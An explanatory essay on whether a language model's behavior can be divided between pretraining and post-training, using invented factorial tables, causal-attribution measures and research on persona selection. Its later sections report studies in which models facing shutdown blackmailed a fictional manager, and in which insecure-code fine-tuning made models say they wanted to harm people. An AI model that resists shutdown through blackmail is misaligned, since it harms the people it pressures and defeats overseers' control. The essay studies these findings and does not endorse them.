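# Can a language model's behavior be divided between its training stages?

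## What it means to divide a behavior between training stages

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Companies turn these networks into assistants like ChatGPT and Claude by training them in several stages, each with its own data and method. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, teaches the network to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training, the final group of stages, teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. People who build or study these systems often trace a behavior mostly to one of the two. Taken literally, this means that the behavior is a total to which each stage contributed a portion. Whether it can be divided this way depends on how the stages combine.

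### How an assistant is built

The Olmo models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, publishes their training data and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimizer then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable.

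Midtraining uses the same method on more specialized text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, weighted toward mathematics, code and general knowledge. The developers included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. They then trained it on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to extend the length of text it can handle. The result is the base model.

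Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the assistant's side of example conversations. Preference optimization comes next. Developers supply pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

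Each stage after pretraining starts from the weights the previous stage produced. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes this sequence for a small Olmo 2 model: midtraining starts from the end of pretraining, fine-tuning from the end of midtraining, preference optimization from the final fine-tuned model, and reinforcement learning from the final preference-optimized model. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) bases its analysis on this dependence and treats midtraining as affecting post-training only through the initial weights it provides. All the stages therefore change the same weights, and the changes a later stage makes depend on the weights it starts from. In reinforcement learning, even the training data depend on the earlier stages, because the model produces the responses that get scored.

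The inputs to training can be divided between its stages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) puts pretraining at 90 to 95 percent of the computation that went into the base model. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives an example with 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 0.6 billion of post-training, which makes post-training 0.015 percent of the text. Post-training's share of the time can be much larger. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues count about 47 days for everything up to the base model and about 9 days for post-training, or 16 percent of the total. These shares are meaningful because tokens and days add up to a total, but they measure effort, and a short stage can change behavior a great deal.

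### Claims that sound like shares

Claims about behavior often use the same wording. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the model's capabilities on exams "appear to stem primarily from the pre-training process". In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive biases in language models, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality", and concluded that these biases are "mainly shaped by pretraining". By contrast, *Who Put the I in AI?* reports a 2026 argument by Šekrst that models' statements about being or not being conscious are "exclusively due to post-training".

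The words "primarily", "mainly" and "exclusively" express proportions, as does "almost entirely" in the superficial alignment hypothesis. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* quotes this hypothesis as the view that models learn their knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) ask directly which stage is responsible when a model succeeds or fails, "and to what extent?"

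These sentences are worded similarly but rest on different kinds of evidence. OpenAI gave multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-4 before and after post-training, and the averages were 73.7 and 74.0 percent, which can be read as 73.7 points from pretraining and 0.3 from post-training. Itzhak and colleagues took two pretrained models, fine-tuned each on two instruction datasets, and found that models with the same pretrained network had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only the fine-tuning data. Their "mainly" refers to this difference in similarity, so comparing the two findings as "pretraining's share" of exam skill and of bias would mean comparing different quantities.

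### The four-cell table

Varying one ingredient of each stage and training a model on each of the four combinations is a cleaner way to study what each stage contributed. An invented example uses the premortem, a planning exercise in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and ask why. The pretraining ingredient is a body of text about premortems. The post-training ingredient is a recipe that rewards the assistant for using a premortem when a user asks for comments on a plan. The behavior rate is the share of such requests in which the assistant uses one.

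| Invented behavior rates | Post-training without the recipe | Post-training with the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus without the text | 2% | 5% |
| Corpus with the text | 10% | 90% |

All four models are complete assistants. Even the one with neither ingredient has had ordinary pretraining and post-training, and it happens to produce something like a premortem 2 percent of the time. Adding only the text makes the idea available to the model, but nothing encourages the model to use it. Adding only the recipe has little effect because the model so rarely produces a premortem that there is hardly anything to reward.

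Real training runs show this last mechanism. In one experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model that had first been taught the correct derivation reached about 85 percent exact answers with reinforcement learning, while the unmodified base model stalled near 10 percent under the same kind of reward. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) generalizes from earlier work in which researchers controlled the pretraining mix. It concludes that the same post-training objective can lead to different outcomes, depending on what pretraining has made available.

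Write p₀₀ for the rate with neither ingredient, p₁₀ for the text alone, p₀₁ for the recipe alone and p₁₁ for both. The two ingredients are additive if their joint effect equals the sum of the effects each has alone:

p₁₁ − p₀₀ = (p₁₀ − p₀₀) + (p₀₁ − p₀₀)

The interaction is the amount by which this equation fails. Moving everything to one side gives

interaction = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

which is also the formula that *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses for patients who receive two treatments, one of them, or neither. Medicine met the problem long ago. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for medical researchers, illustrates it with oral contraceptives and an inherited clotting mutation, each of which raises the risk of thrombosis, and advises asking how the joint effect differs from the separate ones.

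In the invented table, the behavior rises 88 points, from 2 to 90 percent. The text alone raises it by 8 points, to 10 percent, and the recipe alone raises it by 3, to 5 percent. If these effects were additive, the model with both would reach 13 percent. The interaction is therefore 90 − 10 − 5 + 2 = 77 points, or seven eighths of the rise.

Those 77 points make it difficult to assign any percentage. They appear only when both the text and the recipe are present, and the four rates give no reason to credit them to one over the other. Crediting them to the text gives pretraining 85 of the 88 points, about 97 percent. Crediting them to the recipe gives pretraining 8 of 88, about 9 percent. People have proposed rules for splitting the 77 points, but any such rule is an addition to the data and needs its own defense.

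The same problem arises when we ask about only one ingredient. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*, a paper on disease risks, explains the interaction as a difference between differences. Adding the text raises the rate by 8 points without the recipe and by 85 points with it, so the interaction is again 77 points. The question of how much the text contributed therefore has two correct answers. The 8-point answer bears on whether the text was sufficient for the behavior, and the 85-point answer bears on whether it was necessary.

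These problems don't arise when the ingredients' effects are additive. Suppose the fourth cell held 13 percent. The text would add 8 points with or without the recipe, and the recipe would add 3 points with or without the text. It would then be true that "73 percent of the rise came from pretraining", because the text would account for 8 of the 11 points. Percentage claims can therefore make sense, but they rest on an assumption about the fourth cell that someone has to check.

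Whether two ingredients interact also depends on the scale. On a ratio scale, they don't interact if their combined effect is the product of their separate effects. Here the text multiplies the rate by 5 and the recipe multiplies it by 2.5, so the expected joint rate would be 25 percent. The invented 90 percent is far above that too, but if the joint rate were 25 percent, there would be an interaction in percentage points and none in ratios.

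### What to compare pretraining with

The example varied the pretraining corpus rather than removing pretraining altogether. Zhang and colleagues define the effect of a stage as the difference between the final model and the model that would have resulted without that stage's updates. This definition works well for a round of fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, also trained versions of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning in between, and those versions can be tested like any others. But applying the definition to pretraining would mean post-training a network with random weights, which never becomes a usable model.

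Fine-tuning alone cannot make a working language model from a network that was never pretrained, because the example conversations are far too few to teach a language. *Encoder-Agnostic Adaptation for Conditional Language Generation* (2019) reports a similar test with networks that generate movie reviews. The network without pretraining made clear coherence mistakes, and its output was exceptionally poor when it had only 1,800 training examples. A pretrained network adapted on the same number of examples kept to one movie over several sentences. A developer could supply vastly more examples, but that would amount to pretraining.

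Reinforcement learning does worse. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes a simplified model that must produce a response of N tokens, each chosen from k possibilities, with only one correct answer. If every token is equally likely, the chance of a correct response is 1 in kᴺ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a response of 20 tokens, that is about 1 in 10⁹⁴. The paper's training rule multiplies each update by the reward, so a response that earns no reward leaves the weights unchanged. Real prompts have many acceptable wordings, which improves the odds, but finding one would still take far too many attempts to be practical.

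If a table had a row for "no pretraining", both cells in that row would be roughly zero, whether the behavior was grammar, arithmetic or flattery. The table would show that every behavior depends on pretraining, which is true but doesn't help distinguish one behavior from another. The table therefore has to compare pretraining on a particular text with pretraining on whatever would have replaced it.

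That choice limits "due to pretraining" to a claim about particular text and a particular substitute, and the claim is expensive to test. Itzhak and colleagues dismissed pretraining one model on different corpora as costly and unrealistic. They instead used two existing models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which differ in size and design as well as training text, so their "pretraining" covers every difference between the two networks before fine-tuning. They checked the result on community-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models, which also differ in more than their text. Liu and colleagues ran the cleaner experiment at small scale, pretraining models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters and changing only the mix of text partway through. When code made up 20 percent of the later mix, the largest model's prediction error on Python after fine-tuning fell from 2.17 to 1.89.

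### What hangs on the answer

Developers need to know where to intervene. Researchers usually attribute sycophancy, a model's habit of giving way to a user's opinion without new evidence, to post-training. Huang and Cai (2026) argue in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* that where training can act on the habit depends on whether the model inherits it from pretraining or acquires it later. If contributions were additive, the larger one would be the obvious target. In the invented table, removing either ingredient brings the rate down to 10 percent or less, so the sensible target is whichever is easier to change, and its "share" hardly matters. Good behavior can be lost in the same way. If an assistant's restraint depends on a combination of corpus and recipe, a company can lose most of it by revising the recipe alone. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) see a risk of this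 kind in *Teaching Claude Why*. They attribute blackmail by Anthropic's Claude 4 models in test scenarios largely to gaps in safety training that let pretraining expectations take over. Safety training made up mostly of chats had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but it was not enough once the models used tools. They warn that as laboratories expand reinforcement learning, developers cannot assume that the standard safety data will generalize as well as it used to.

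## Counterfactual effect, necessity and sufficiency

Someone who asks how much a stage contributed to a behavior may want to know how much the behavior would change without the stage, whether a particular instance of the behavior would have been absent without it, or whether the stage would have produced the behavior where it was absent. These questions have different numerical answers, and the invented premortem example is enough to compute all three. In that example, the assistant uses a premortem in 2 percent of responses with neither ingredient, 10 percent with the text alone, 5 percent with the recipe alone and 90 percent with both.

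### Adding an ingredient and taking one away

The addition effect of an ingredient is the change in the rate from adding it to training that has neither ingredient. Adding the text raises the rate by 8 points, and adding the recipe raises it by 3. The removal effect is the change from removing an ingredient from training that has both. Removing the text lowers the rate by 85 points, and removing the recipe lowers it by 80, from 90 to 10 percent.

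The full rise from neither ingredient to both is 88 points, and neither pair of effects adds up to it. The addition effects total 11 points, or 12.5 percent of the rise. The removal effects total 165 points, or 187.5 percent. Both totals miss by exactly the interaction, which was 77 points:

sum of addition effects = rise − interaction = 88 − 77 = 11

sum of removal effects = rise + interaction = 88 + 77 = 165

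The 77 points appear only when both ingredients are present. An addition effect excludes them because it is measured without the other ingredient. Each removal effect includes all of them, so adding the two removal effects counts them twice.

Which effect matters depends on what the developer already has. A company with neither ingredient should expect to gain 8 points from adding the text alone or 3 from adding the recipe alone. A company that has the finished assistant and wants to simplify its training should expect to lose 85 points by removing the text or 80 by removing the recipe. If that company measured the recipe's effect on a corpus without the text, found a gain of 3 points and dropped the recipe as useless, its assistant would fall from 90 percent to 10.

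Zhang and colleagues define a stage's effect as what would change if the stage were removed and all the later updates were still carried out. Removing something from pretraining therefore means repeating post-training on a network that never had it, not just deleting it from the finished model. Measuring this removal effect takes far more compute for pretraining text than for the post-training recipe, which requires repeating only post-training.

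### Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

A difference in percentage points doesn't show how often an ingredient was responsible for a behavior. Suppose one ingredient raises a rare behavior from 1 to 10 percent of responses, another raises a common behavior from 90 to 99 percent, and neither ever suppresses the behavior. Both effects are 9 points. In the rare case, 9 of every 10 occurrences would vanish without the ingredient, but it produces the behavior in only 9 of the 99 responses per hundred that would otherwise lack the behavior. In the common case, only 9 of every 99 occurrences depend on the ingredient, but it produces the behavior in 9 of the 10 responses per hundred that would otherwise lack the behavior.

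The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation* (1999), gave these two proportions formal definitions. Applied to a training ingredient, they are:

necessity = the probability that the behavior would have been absent without the ingredient, given that the ingredient and the behavior are both present

sufficiency = the probability that the ingredient would have produced the behavior, given that the ingredient and the behavior are both absent

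Courts are usually concerned with necessity, since the plaintiff must prove that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's action. Sufficiency matters more to a policymaker who wants to know what an exposure would do to people who are still healthy. Pearl argued that a good explanation needs both. If necessity were enough, the oxygen in a room would explain a fire, because the fire could not have happened without it. But requiring a general tendency to produce the effect would rule out a shot from a thousand meters away as the explanation for a death, because such shots rarely hit.

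Pearl returned to the fire example in a later paper, *Sufficient Causes*, which computes the sufficiency of oxygen and of a match from how often each is present. If a fire needs both and they occur independently, the sufficiency of oxygen is the probability that someone strikes a match, and the sufficiency of the match is the probability that there is oxygen. If 99 rooms out of 100 have oxygen and 1 out of 100 has a struck match, oxygen has a sufficiency of 0.01 and the match 0.99, although both are fully necessary. Pretraining as a whole resembles the oxygen, since every behavior of an assistant needs it.

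These probabilities concern what would have happened to the same case under other conditions, so observed rates don't generally determine them. Tian and Pearl (2000), in a sequel also titled *Probabilities of causation*, proved that they do under two assumptions. One is no confounding, meaning that cases with and without the ingredient would have responded alike under the same conditions. The premortem example meets this assumption because the developer decides which ingredients go in and gives all four models the same requests. A comparison of existing models, such as the OLMo and T5 networks that Itzhak and colleagues used, may not, because the models differ in more than one ingredient.

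The other assumption is that the ingredient never prevents the behavior. In the example, there must be no request that would have drawn a premortem from the model without the ingredient but fails to draw one from the model with it. Write a for the behavior rate with the ingredient and b for the rate without it. Under both assumptions,

necessity = (a − b) / a

sufficiency = (a − b) / (1 − b)

The numerator is the proportion of cases that would show the behavior with the ingredient but not without it. For necessity, the denominator is the proportion of cases that show the behavior when the ingredient is present, and for sufficiency, it is the proportion that lack the behavior when the ingredient is absent.

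With two ingredients, each calculation must also specify whether the other ingredient is present. The finished assistant has both, so the text's necessity is (0.90 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.94 and the recipe's is (0.90 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.89. When the other ingredient is absent, the text's sufficiency is (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.08 and the recipe's is (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.03.

| Measure in the premortem example | Text | Recipe |
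|---|---|---|
| Addition effect | 8 points | 3 points |
| Removal effect | 85 points | 80 points |
| Necessity, other ingredient present | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Sufficiency, other ingredient absent | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Sufficiency, other ingredient present | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Nearly all of the assistant's premortems depend on both the text and the recipe, and either one alone would produce almost none of them. The last two rows also show that an ingredient's sufficiency depends on what else is in place. The text's sufficiency rises from 0.08 to 0.89 when the recipe is already there.

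The assumption that an ingredient never prevents the behavior may well be false. A recipe that rewards premortems could, on some requests, push the model toward a different kind of critique. Tian and Pearl showed that without this assumption the simple formulas give only the lowest possible values of necessity and sufficiency, and they also derived the highest. In the premortem example the ranges are narrow. The text's necessity is between 0.94 and 1 and the recipe's is between 0.89 and 1, while sufficiency with the other ingredient absent is at most 0.10 for the text and 0.05 for the recipe. The ranges are much wider when the behavior's rates are closer to 50 percent. If an ingredient raised a behavior from 50 to 60 percent, its necessity could be anything from 0.17 to 0.83.

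Necessity does have an advantage over the removal effect when conditions change after training. Pearl proved that randomly blocking an outcome leaves the necessity of its cause unchanged. Suppose the company adds a filter that deletes half of all premortems at random. The rate with both ingredients falls from 90 to 45 percent, and the rate with the recipe alone falls from 5 to 2.5. The text's removal effect falls from 85 points to 42.5, but its necessity stays at 0.94.

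### Training runs and sampled responses

In medicine the cases are usually people. For a language model, a case could be a training run or a sampled response, and in the premortem example it is a response. A necessity of 0.94 for the text means that 94 percent of the responses in which the finished assistant used a premortem would have lacked one if the developer had trained the model on the other corpus.

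Treating each training run as a case would require an outcome that a whole model either has or lacks, such as using premortems in more than half of its responses. By that standard, only the model with both ingredients shows the behavior. Each ingredient would then look completely necessary and, on its own, completely insufficient, and the cutoff would hide the difference between 5 and 10 percent. Training also involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the data, so a second run with the same ingredients might come out differently. Estimating the probability of the outcome would require training many models for each combination of ingredients, which is rarely affordable for large models.

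An assistant normally draws each token at random, so the same request can produce a premortem on one attempt and not on the next. Pearl's definitions assume that each case has a fixed outcome under each condition. He showed that if a case has only a probability of the outcome, the probabilities of causation have no unique value. Deciding whether a particular response would have contained a premortem without the text requires a rule for pairing it with a response from the other model. If the paired draws are independent and every request has the same rates, the text's necessity is the chance that the model without the text leaves out the premortem, which is 0.95. The simple formula gave 0.94, so the choice of rule hardly matters here.

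A developer can avoid the pairing problem by making each model always choose its most probable next token. Each model then has one response to every request, and the developer can compare all four models on the same request. Tian and Pearl note that in their setting nobody can ever observe how the same case responds both with and without the cause. With language models, the developer can observe both, count the requests for which the ingredient made the difference, and look for any in which it prevented the behavior. The count would apply only to those four models, and another set of training runs could give a different one.

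### When either ingredient is enough

In the premortem example, the ingredients produce the habit only in combination. They could also be substitutes. Suppose the corpus contains thousands of worked examples in which an adviser answers a plan with a premortem, and post-training uses complete demonstrations instead of rewarding premortems the model happens to produce. Either the corpus or post-training would then be enough to teach the habit by itself.

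| Second set of invented rates | Post-training without the recipe | Post-training with the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus without the text | 2% | 90% |
| Corpus with the text | 90% | 92% |

Removing either the text or the recipe alone lowers the rate from 92 to 90 percent, so each has a removal effect of 2 points and a necessity of 0.02. A removal test therefore attributes almost none of the behavior to either stage, even though the rate would be only 2 percent with neither. The addition effects are 88 points each, and their sum is almost twice the 90-point rise from adding both. Each ingredient has a sufficiency of 0.90 when the other is absent. The interaction is 92 − 90 − 90 + 2 = −86 points. Because it is negative, the removal effects now add up to less than the 90-point rise, and the addition effects add up to more.

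Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) begins with a real case in which three police marksmen shot a barrister during a siege in London. The post-mortem found that each of the three wounds could have killed him on its own. He would still have died if any single shot had missed, so by the "but for" test, none of the shots caused his death.

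One defense of the test is to describe the outcome more precisely. Without the first marksman's shot, the man would not have died in exactly the way he did. Lagnado and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the inquiry is about the fact that he died, and the details make no difference to that. A similar defense for the assistant is that it would probably word its premortems differently without the text. That might matter to someone studying its style, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know why the assistant uses premortems at all.

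Developers often look for the source of a behavior by removing training ingredients one at a time. If either of two ingredients is enough to produce a harmful behavior, removing just one will barely change it, and the developer may wrongly conclude that neither contributes to it. Only a run that leaves out both would reveal the cause. The same redundancy helps when the developer wants to keep a behavior, because dropping one ingredient later would reduce it by only 2 points.

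### Attributable fractions above 100 percent

Epidemiologists have dealt with totals like 187.5 percent for decades. Much of their thinking goes back to Kenneth Rothman's 1976 paper "Causes", whose influence VanderWeele (2017) reviews in *The Continuing Need for the Sufficient Cause Model Today*. Rothman defined a cause as something that initiates or permits, "alone or in conjunction with other causes", a sequence of events leading to an effect (quoted in *Types of causes*).

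Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, set out the resulting model. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce the disease. Each condition is a component cause, and if any one is missing, that set does not produce the disease. Diagrams of the model show each sufficient cause as a pie and its components as slices. A disease usually has several sufficient causes, and one component can appear in more than one of them.

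The components of a sufficient cause don't have to act at the same time. In one of Rothman and Greenland's examples, a head injury permanently damages a person's balance, and many years later the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice both belong to the same sufficient cause. Text from early in pretraining and a reward given months later can also belong to the same sufficient cause of a model's behavior.

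The model also explains why an ingredient's measured strength varies. An ingredient has a large effect where the other slices of its pie, which Rothman and Greenland call its causal complements, are common. Adding the text to a corpus would usually have a large effect if every laboratory used the premortem recipe and little effect if the recipe were rare, even though the ingredients would work together in the same way.

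Several components can be essential to the same case, so the whole case can be attributed to each of them. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for people who only smoke, 3 for people who only drink and 12 for people who do both. Among people who do both, the rate would be 3 without smoking, so 9 of every 12 cases (75 percent) are attributable to smoking. It would be 4 without drinking, so 8 of every 12 (67 percent) are attributable to drinking. These fractions total 142 percent even though smoking and drinking don't interact on a ratio scale, where smoking multiplies the rate by 4, drinking by 3, and both together by 12.

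Real data give similar totals. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a study of lung cancer in which the risk was 0.12 percent with neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95 percent with smoking alone, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone and 4.51 percent with both. Applying the formula for necessity to these rates gives about 85 percent for smoking and 79 percent for asbestos, or 164 percent in total. Such sums have no upper limit. *The causal pie model* adapts an example of Rothman's in which a lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. Each of the five is fully necessary for the light, so the total is 500 percent.

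Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute in which experts overlooked this. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that occupational exposures might account for as much as 40 percent of cancers. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much that far less than 40 percent remained. The estimate may have been too high, but the critics could not show this by subtracting the shares of other causes, because they were assuming that each cancer has only one cause. In the example, 94 percent of the assistant's premortems depend on pretraining text and 89 percent depend on the recipe, so it would be the same mistake to subtract 94 from 100 and conclude that post-training can account for at most 6 percent.

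Luo and colleagues describe types of cases that show the overlap. Some patients would develop cancer regardless of smoking and asbestos, some only if exposed to a particular one of them, some if exposed to either, and some only if exposed to both. The premortem requests can be sorted the same way if neither ingredient ever prevents the behavior. Out of every 100 requests, 2 would get a premortem regardless, 77 to 80 would need both ingredients, and 8 to 11 would need just one. The four rates can't narrow these ranges, because they don't measure how often the text alone and the recipe alone would succeed on the same requests.

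This classification does give percentages that add to 100. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* similarly gives weights to classes of pies instead of individual exposures. In the premortem example, about 86 to 89 percent of the premortems would fall into the class that needs both ingredients. That is useful to know, but it means that most of the behavior can't be assigned to either stage alone.

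Someone has to choose a rule to divide that category. Luo and colleagues split responsibility equally between the two exposures whenever a case needed both or either would have been enough. For a worker with lung cancer who smoked and had contact with asbestos, this gives 51.77 percent to smoking, 45.57 percent to asbestos and 2.66 percent to background risk. They defend the equal split by appealing to symmetry and fairness. The same kind of reasoning supports the Shapley value, which averages an ingredient's effects over the orders in which it could be added. The cancer rates don't determine the split, so a court with reason to prefer 70 to 30 could use that instead.

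## The view that pretraining supplies and post-training selects

Many people who build language models think pretraining and post-training make different kinds of contribution, whereas an equal split of responsibility treats them as the same kind. On the selection view, pretraining supplies the concepts and characters a model can draw on, and post-training picks among them. People who hold this view often trace a behavior to pretraining, but their reasons have little to do with adding up each stage's effects.

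### From formats to characters

The view became widely known in 2023 as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*. It holds that nearly all learning happens in pretraining, and that alignment, their term for post-training, teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant, and they found that 1,000 examples could make one follow instructions well. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) review other evidence for the hypothesis in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. Developers can adapt a model by training add-on weights that amount to less than 1 percent of its parameters, and a carefully designed prompt can make a base model follow instructions without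 changing its weights.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, kept the main idea but rejected the word "superficial". In his elicitation account, post-training consists of "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". He compares it to Formula 1, where most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score on a set of evaluations rose from 35 to 48 between versions, although the developers did not change most of its pretraining.

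Lambert objects to the word "superficial" because post-training changes much more than style. A base model trained with reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can learn to write long chains of reasoning, and it then scores higher on other reasoning tests too. He still counts this as elicitation. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now works far better than developers' earlier attempts to teach mathematics with millions of worked solutions, and so few problems are unlikely to have taught the model mathematics from nothing.

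He accepts that post-training can also teach new skills. But he says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data. That may be sensible advice for a developer, but it makes the elicitation account hard to test, because pretraining corpora are so large that a defender can nearly always suppose they contained something similar.

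Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extended the idea from skills to character in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, predicting text about people requires some model of what those people believe and want, so in pretraining the network learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines the network's picture of one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. The researchers aimed to name the idea and collect the evidence, and they don't claim it as their own.

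Some of that evidence comes from odd side effects of fine-tuning. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and the models then said in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people. According to the persona selection model, training on a response makes the kinds of characters who would give it more probable. A programmer who inserts vulnerabilities unasked is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. When the researchers changed the prompts to request insecure code and kept the same responses, the wider misbehavior did not appear, because a helpful programmer would also write such code on request.

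Other evidence comes from the networks' internal activity. In one of OpenAI's models, researchers found a pattern of activity that strongly controls this side effect, and the same pattern appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted patterns for individual traits early in pretraining and found that adding them to the finished assistant's activity still changed those traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect emotional content in the activity of base models as well as in that of their post-trained versions. These results show that post-training keeps much of what pretraining built, but they don't rule out that it also adds something new. Marks and colleagues warn that whatever post-training builds from scratch may be harder to interpret, so researchers would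 tend to find the reused parts.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect reuse. Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations in which the assistant behaves as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. A network that can already simulate such people can fit those conversations by adapting that ability, which is probably easier than learning a new mechanism. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into different limbs in different vertebrates.

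They are unsure how complete the account is. Post-training might produce goals that belong to no character, or a mechanism that switches between characters. In one of their examples, a model trained to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, no character would be lying, but the system as a whole would deceive its users, and studying the Assistant's honesty would not reveal the deception.

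Longer post-training adds to their doubts, because it gives a network more opportunity to learn from scratch. Reinforcement learning can teach a network this way in principle, since networks that began with random weights have reached superhuman play in chess and Go without human examples. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the persona selection model's predictions getting worse during 2025, when developers substantially expanded post-training, but they think it plausible that the model could become much less useful.

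### Why supplying and selecting differ in kind

Supply fixes which behaviors are within reach, and selection fixes which of them appears. *R²A* (2026), a paper on making models adopt personas, expresses a similar idea as a formula. In simplified form,

probability of a behavior = sum over characters of (probability that the model adopts the character × probability that the character shows the behavior)

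The four invented premortem rates fit this formula if only one character, a skeptical reviewer, ever uses premortems.

| Training | Model adopts the reviewer | Reviewer uses a premortem | Behavior rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ingredient | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Recipe alone | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Text alone | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Both | 90% | 100% | 90% |

The text changes what the reviewer does, while the recipe changes how often the model plays the reviewer. These two probabilities multiply to give the rate of premortems, so neither is one stage's share of the 90 percent. How well the recipe selects also depends on the supply. It raises the probability that the model plays the reviewer to 90 percent when the reviewer always produces something to reward, but only to 25 percent when the reviewer seldom does.

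Because of this dependence, a change in what pretraining supplies can also have little visible effect until post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining included documents about a desired persona. At the end of pretraining, it scored 52.1 percent on a test of its values, against 49.3 percent for an ordinary model. After both models went through the same post-training, the scores were 66.7 and 55.2 percent.

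However, the formula doesn't assign its two factors to the two stages. Both depend on the finished weights, and the prompt affects which character the model adopts. Post-training could raise the behavior rate by making the reviewer better at premortems, which would be a change in supply. The selection view therefore needs separate evidence that post-training mostly leaves the characters as they are and changes which one the model plays.

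Philosophers draw a related distinction between triggering and structuring causes. *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (Oftedal, 2005) takes it from Fred Dretske, whose example is a computer operator who moves a cursor by pressing a key. The key press is the triggering cause of the movement. The wiring and the software are structuring causes, the background conditions that make a key press move the cursor. The cursor would not move without them, but the key press explains why it moved when it did.

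Oftedal used the distinction to sort out a dispute about genes. Neven Sesardic held that statistics on human differences can reveal genetic causes, and Richard Lewontin denied it. Oftedal argues that they were asking different questions. Researchers who ask which genetic differences matter within an existing range of environments treat those differences as the triggering cause, and the environments and developmental pathways as structuring causes. Sesardic was content to hold that background fixed, while Lewontin kept pointing out that it could change and that the effect of the genes could then change too.

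On this account, which stage is the trigger and which is the structure depends on the question. If a developer post-trains one base model in several ways and compares the results, pretraining stays fixed, so it is the structure and post-training is the trigger. If a developer instead pretrains on two corpora and then uses the same post-training recipe for both, the pretraining text is the trigger. The selection view fits the first comparison, which developers can make more often because it is cheaper. This may be part of why the view seems natural to them.

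### Why Claude blackmailed in tests

Anthropic's blackmail study is a practical example of the choice between the two causes. In the test, a model working for a fictional organization learned from emails that its managers were about to shut it down and that one of them was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96 percent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent.

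Kutasov and colleagues began with three hypotheses. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded such behavior by accident. Training for other purposes, such as improving capabilities, might have generalized badly. Or gaps in the safety training might have let expectations from pretraining take over, which the researchers came to think was largely responsible.

This hypothesis has two halves, and researchers tested both. To change the expectations from pretraining, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well and then on ordinary conversations. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained without the stories. A larger collection also included documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to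 have. With that collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

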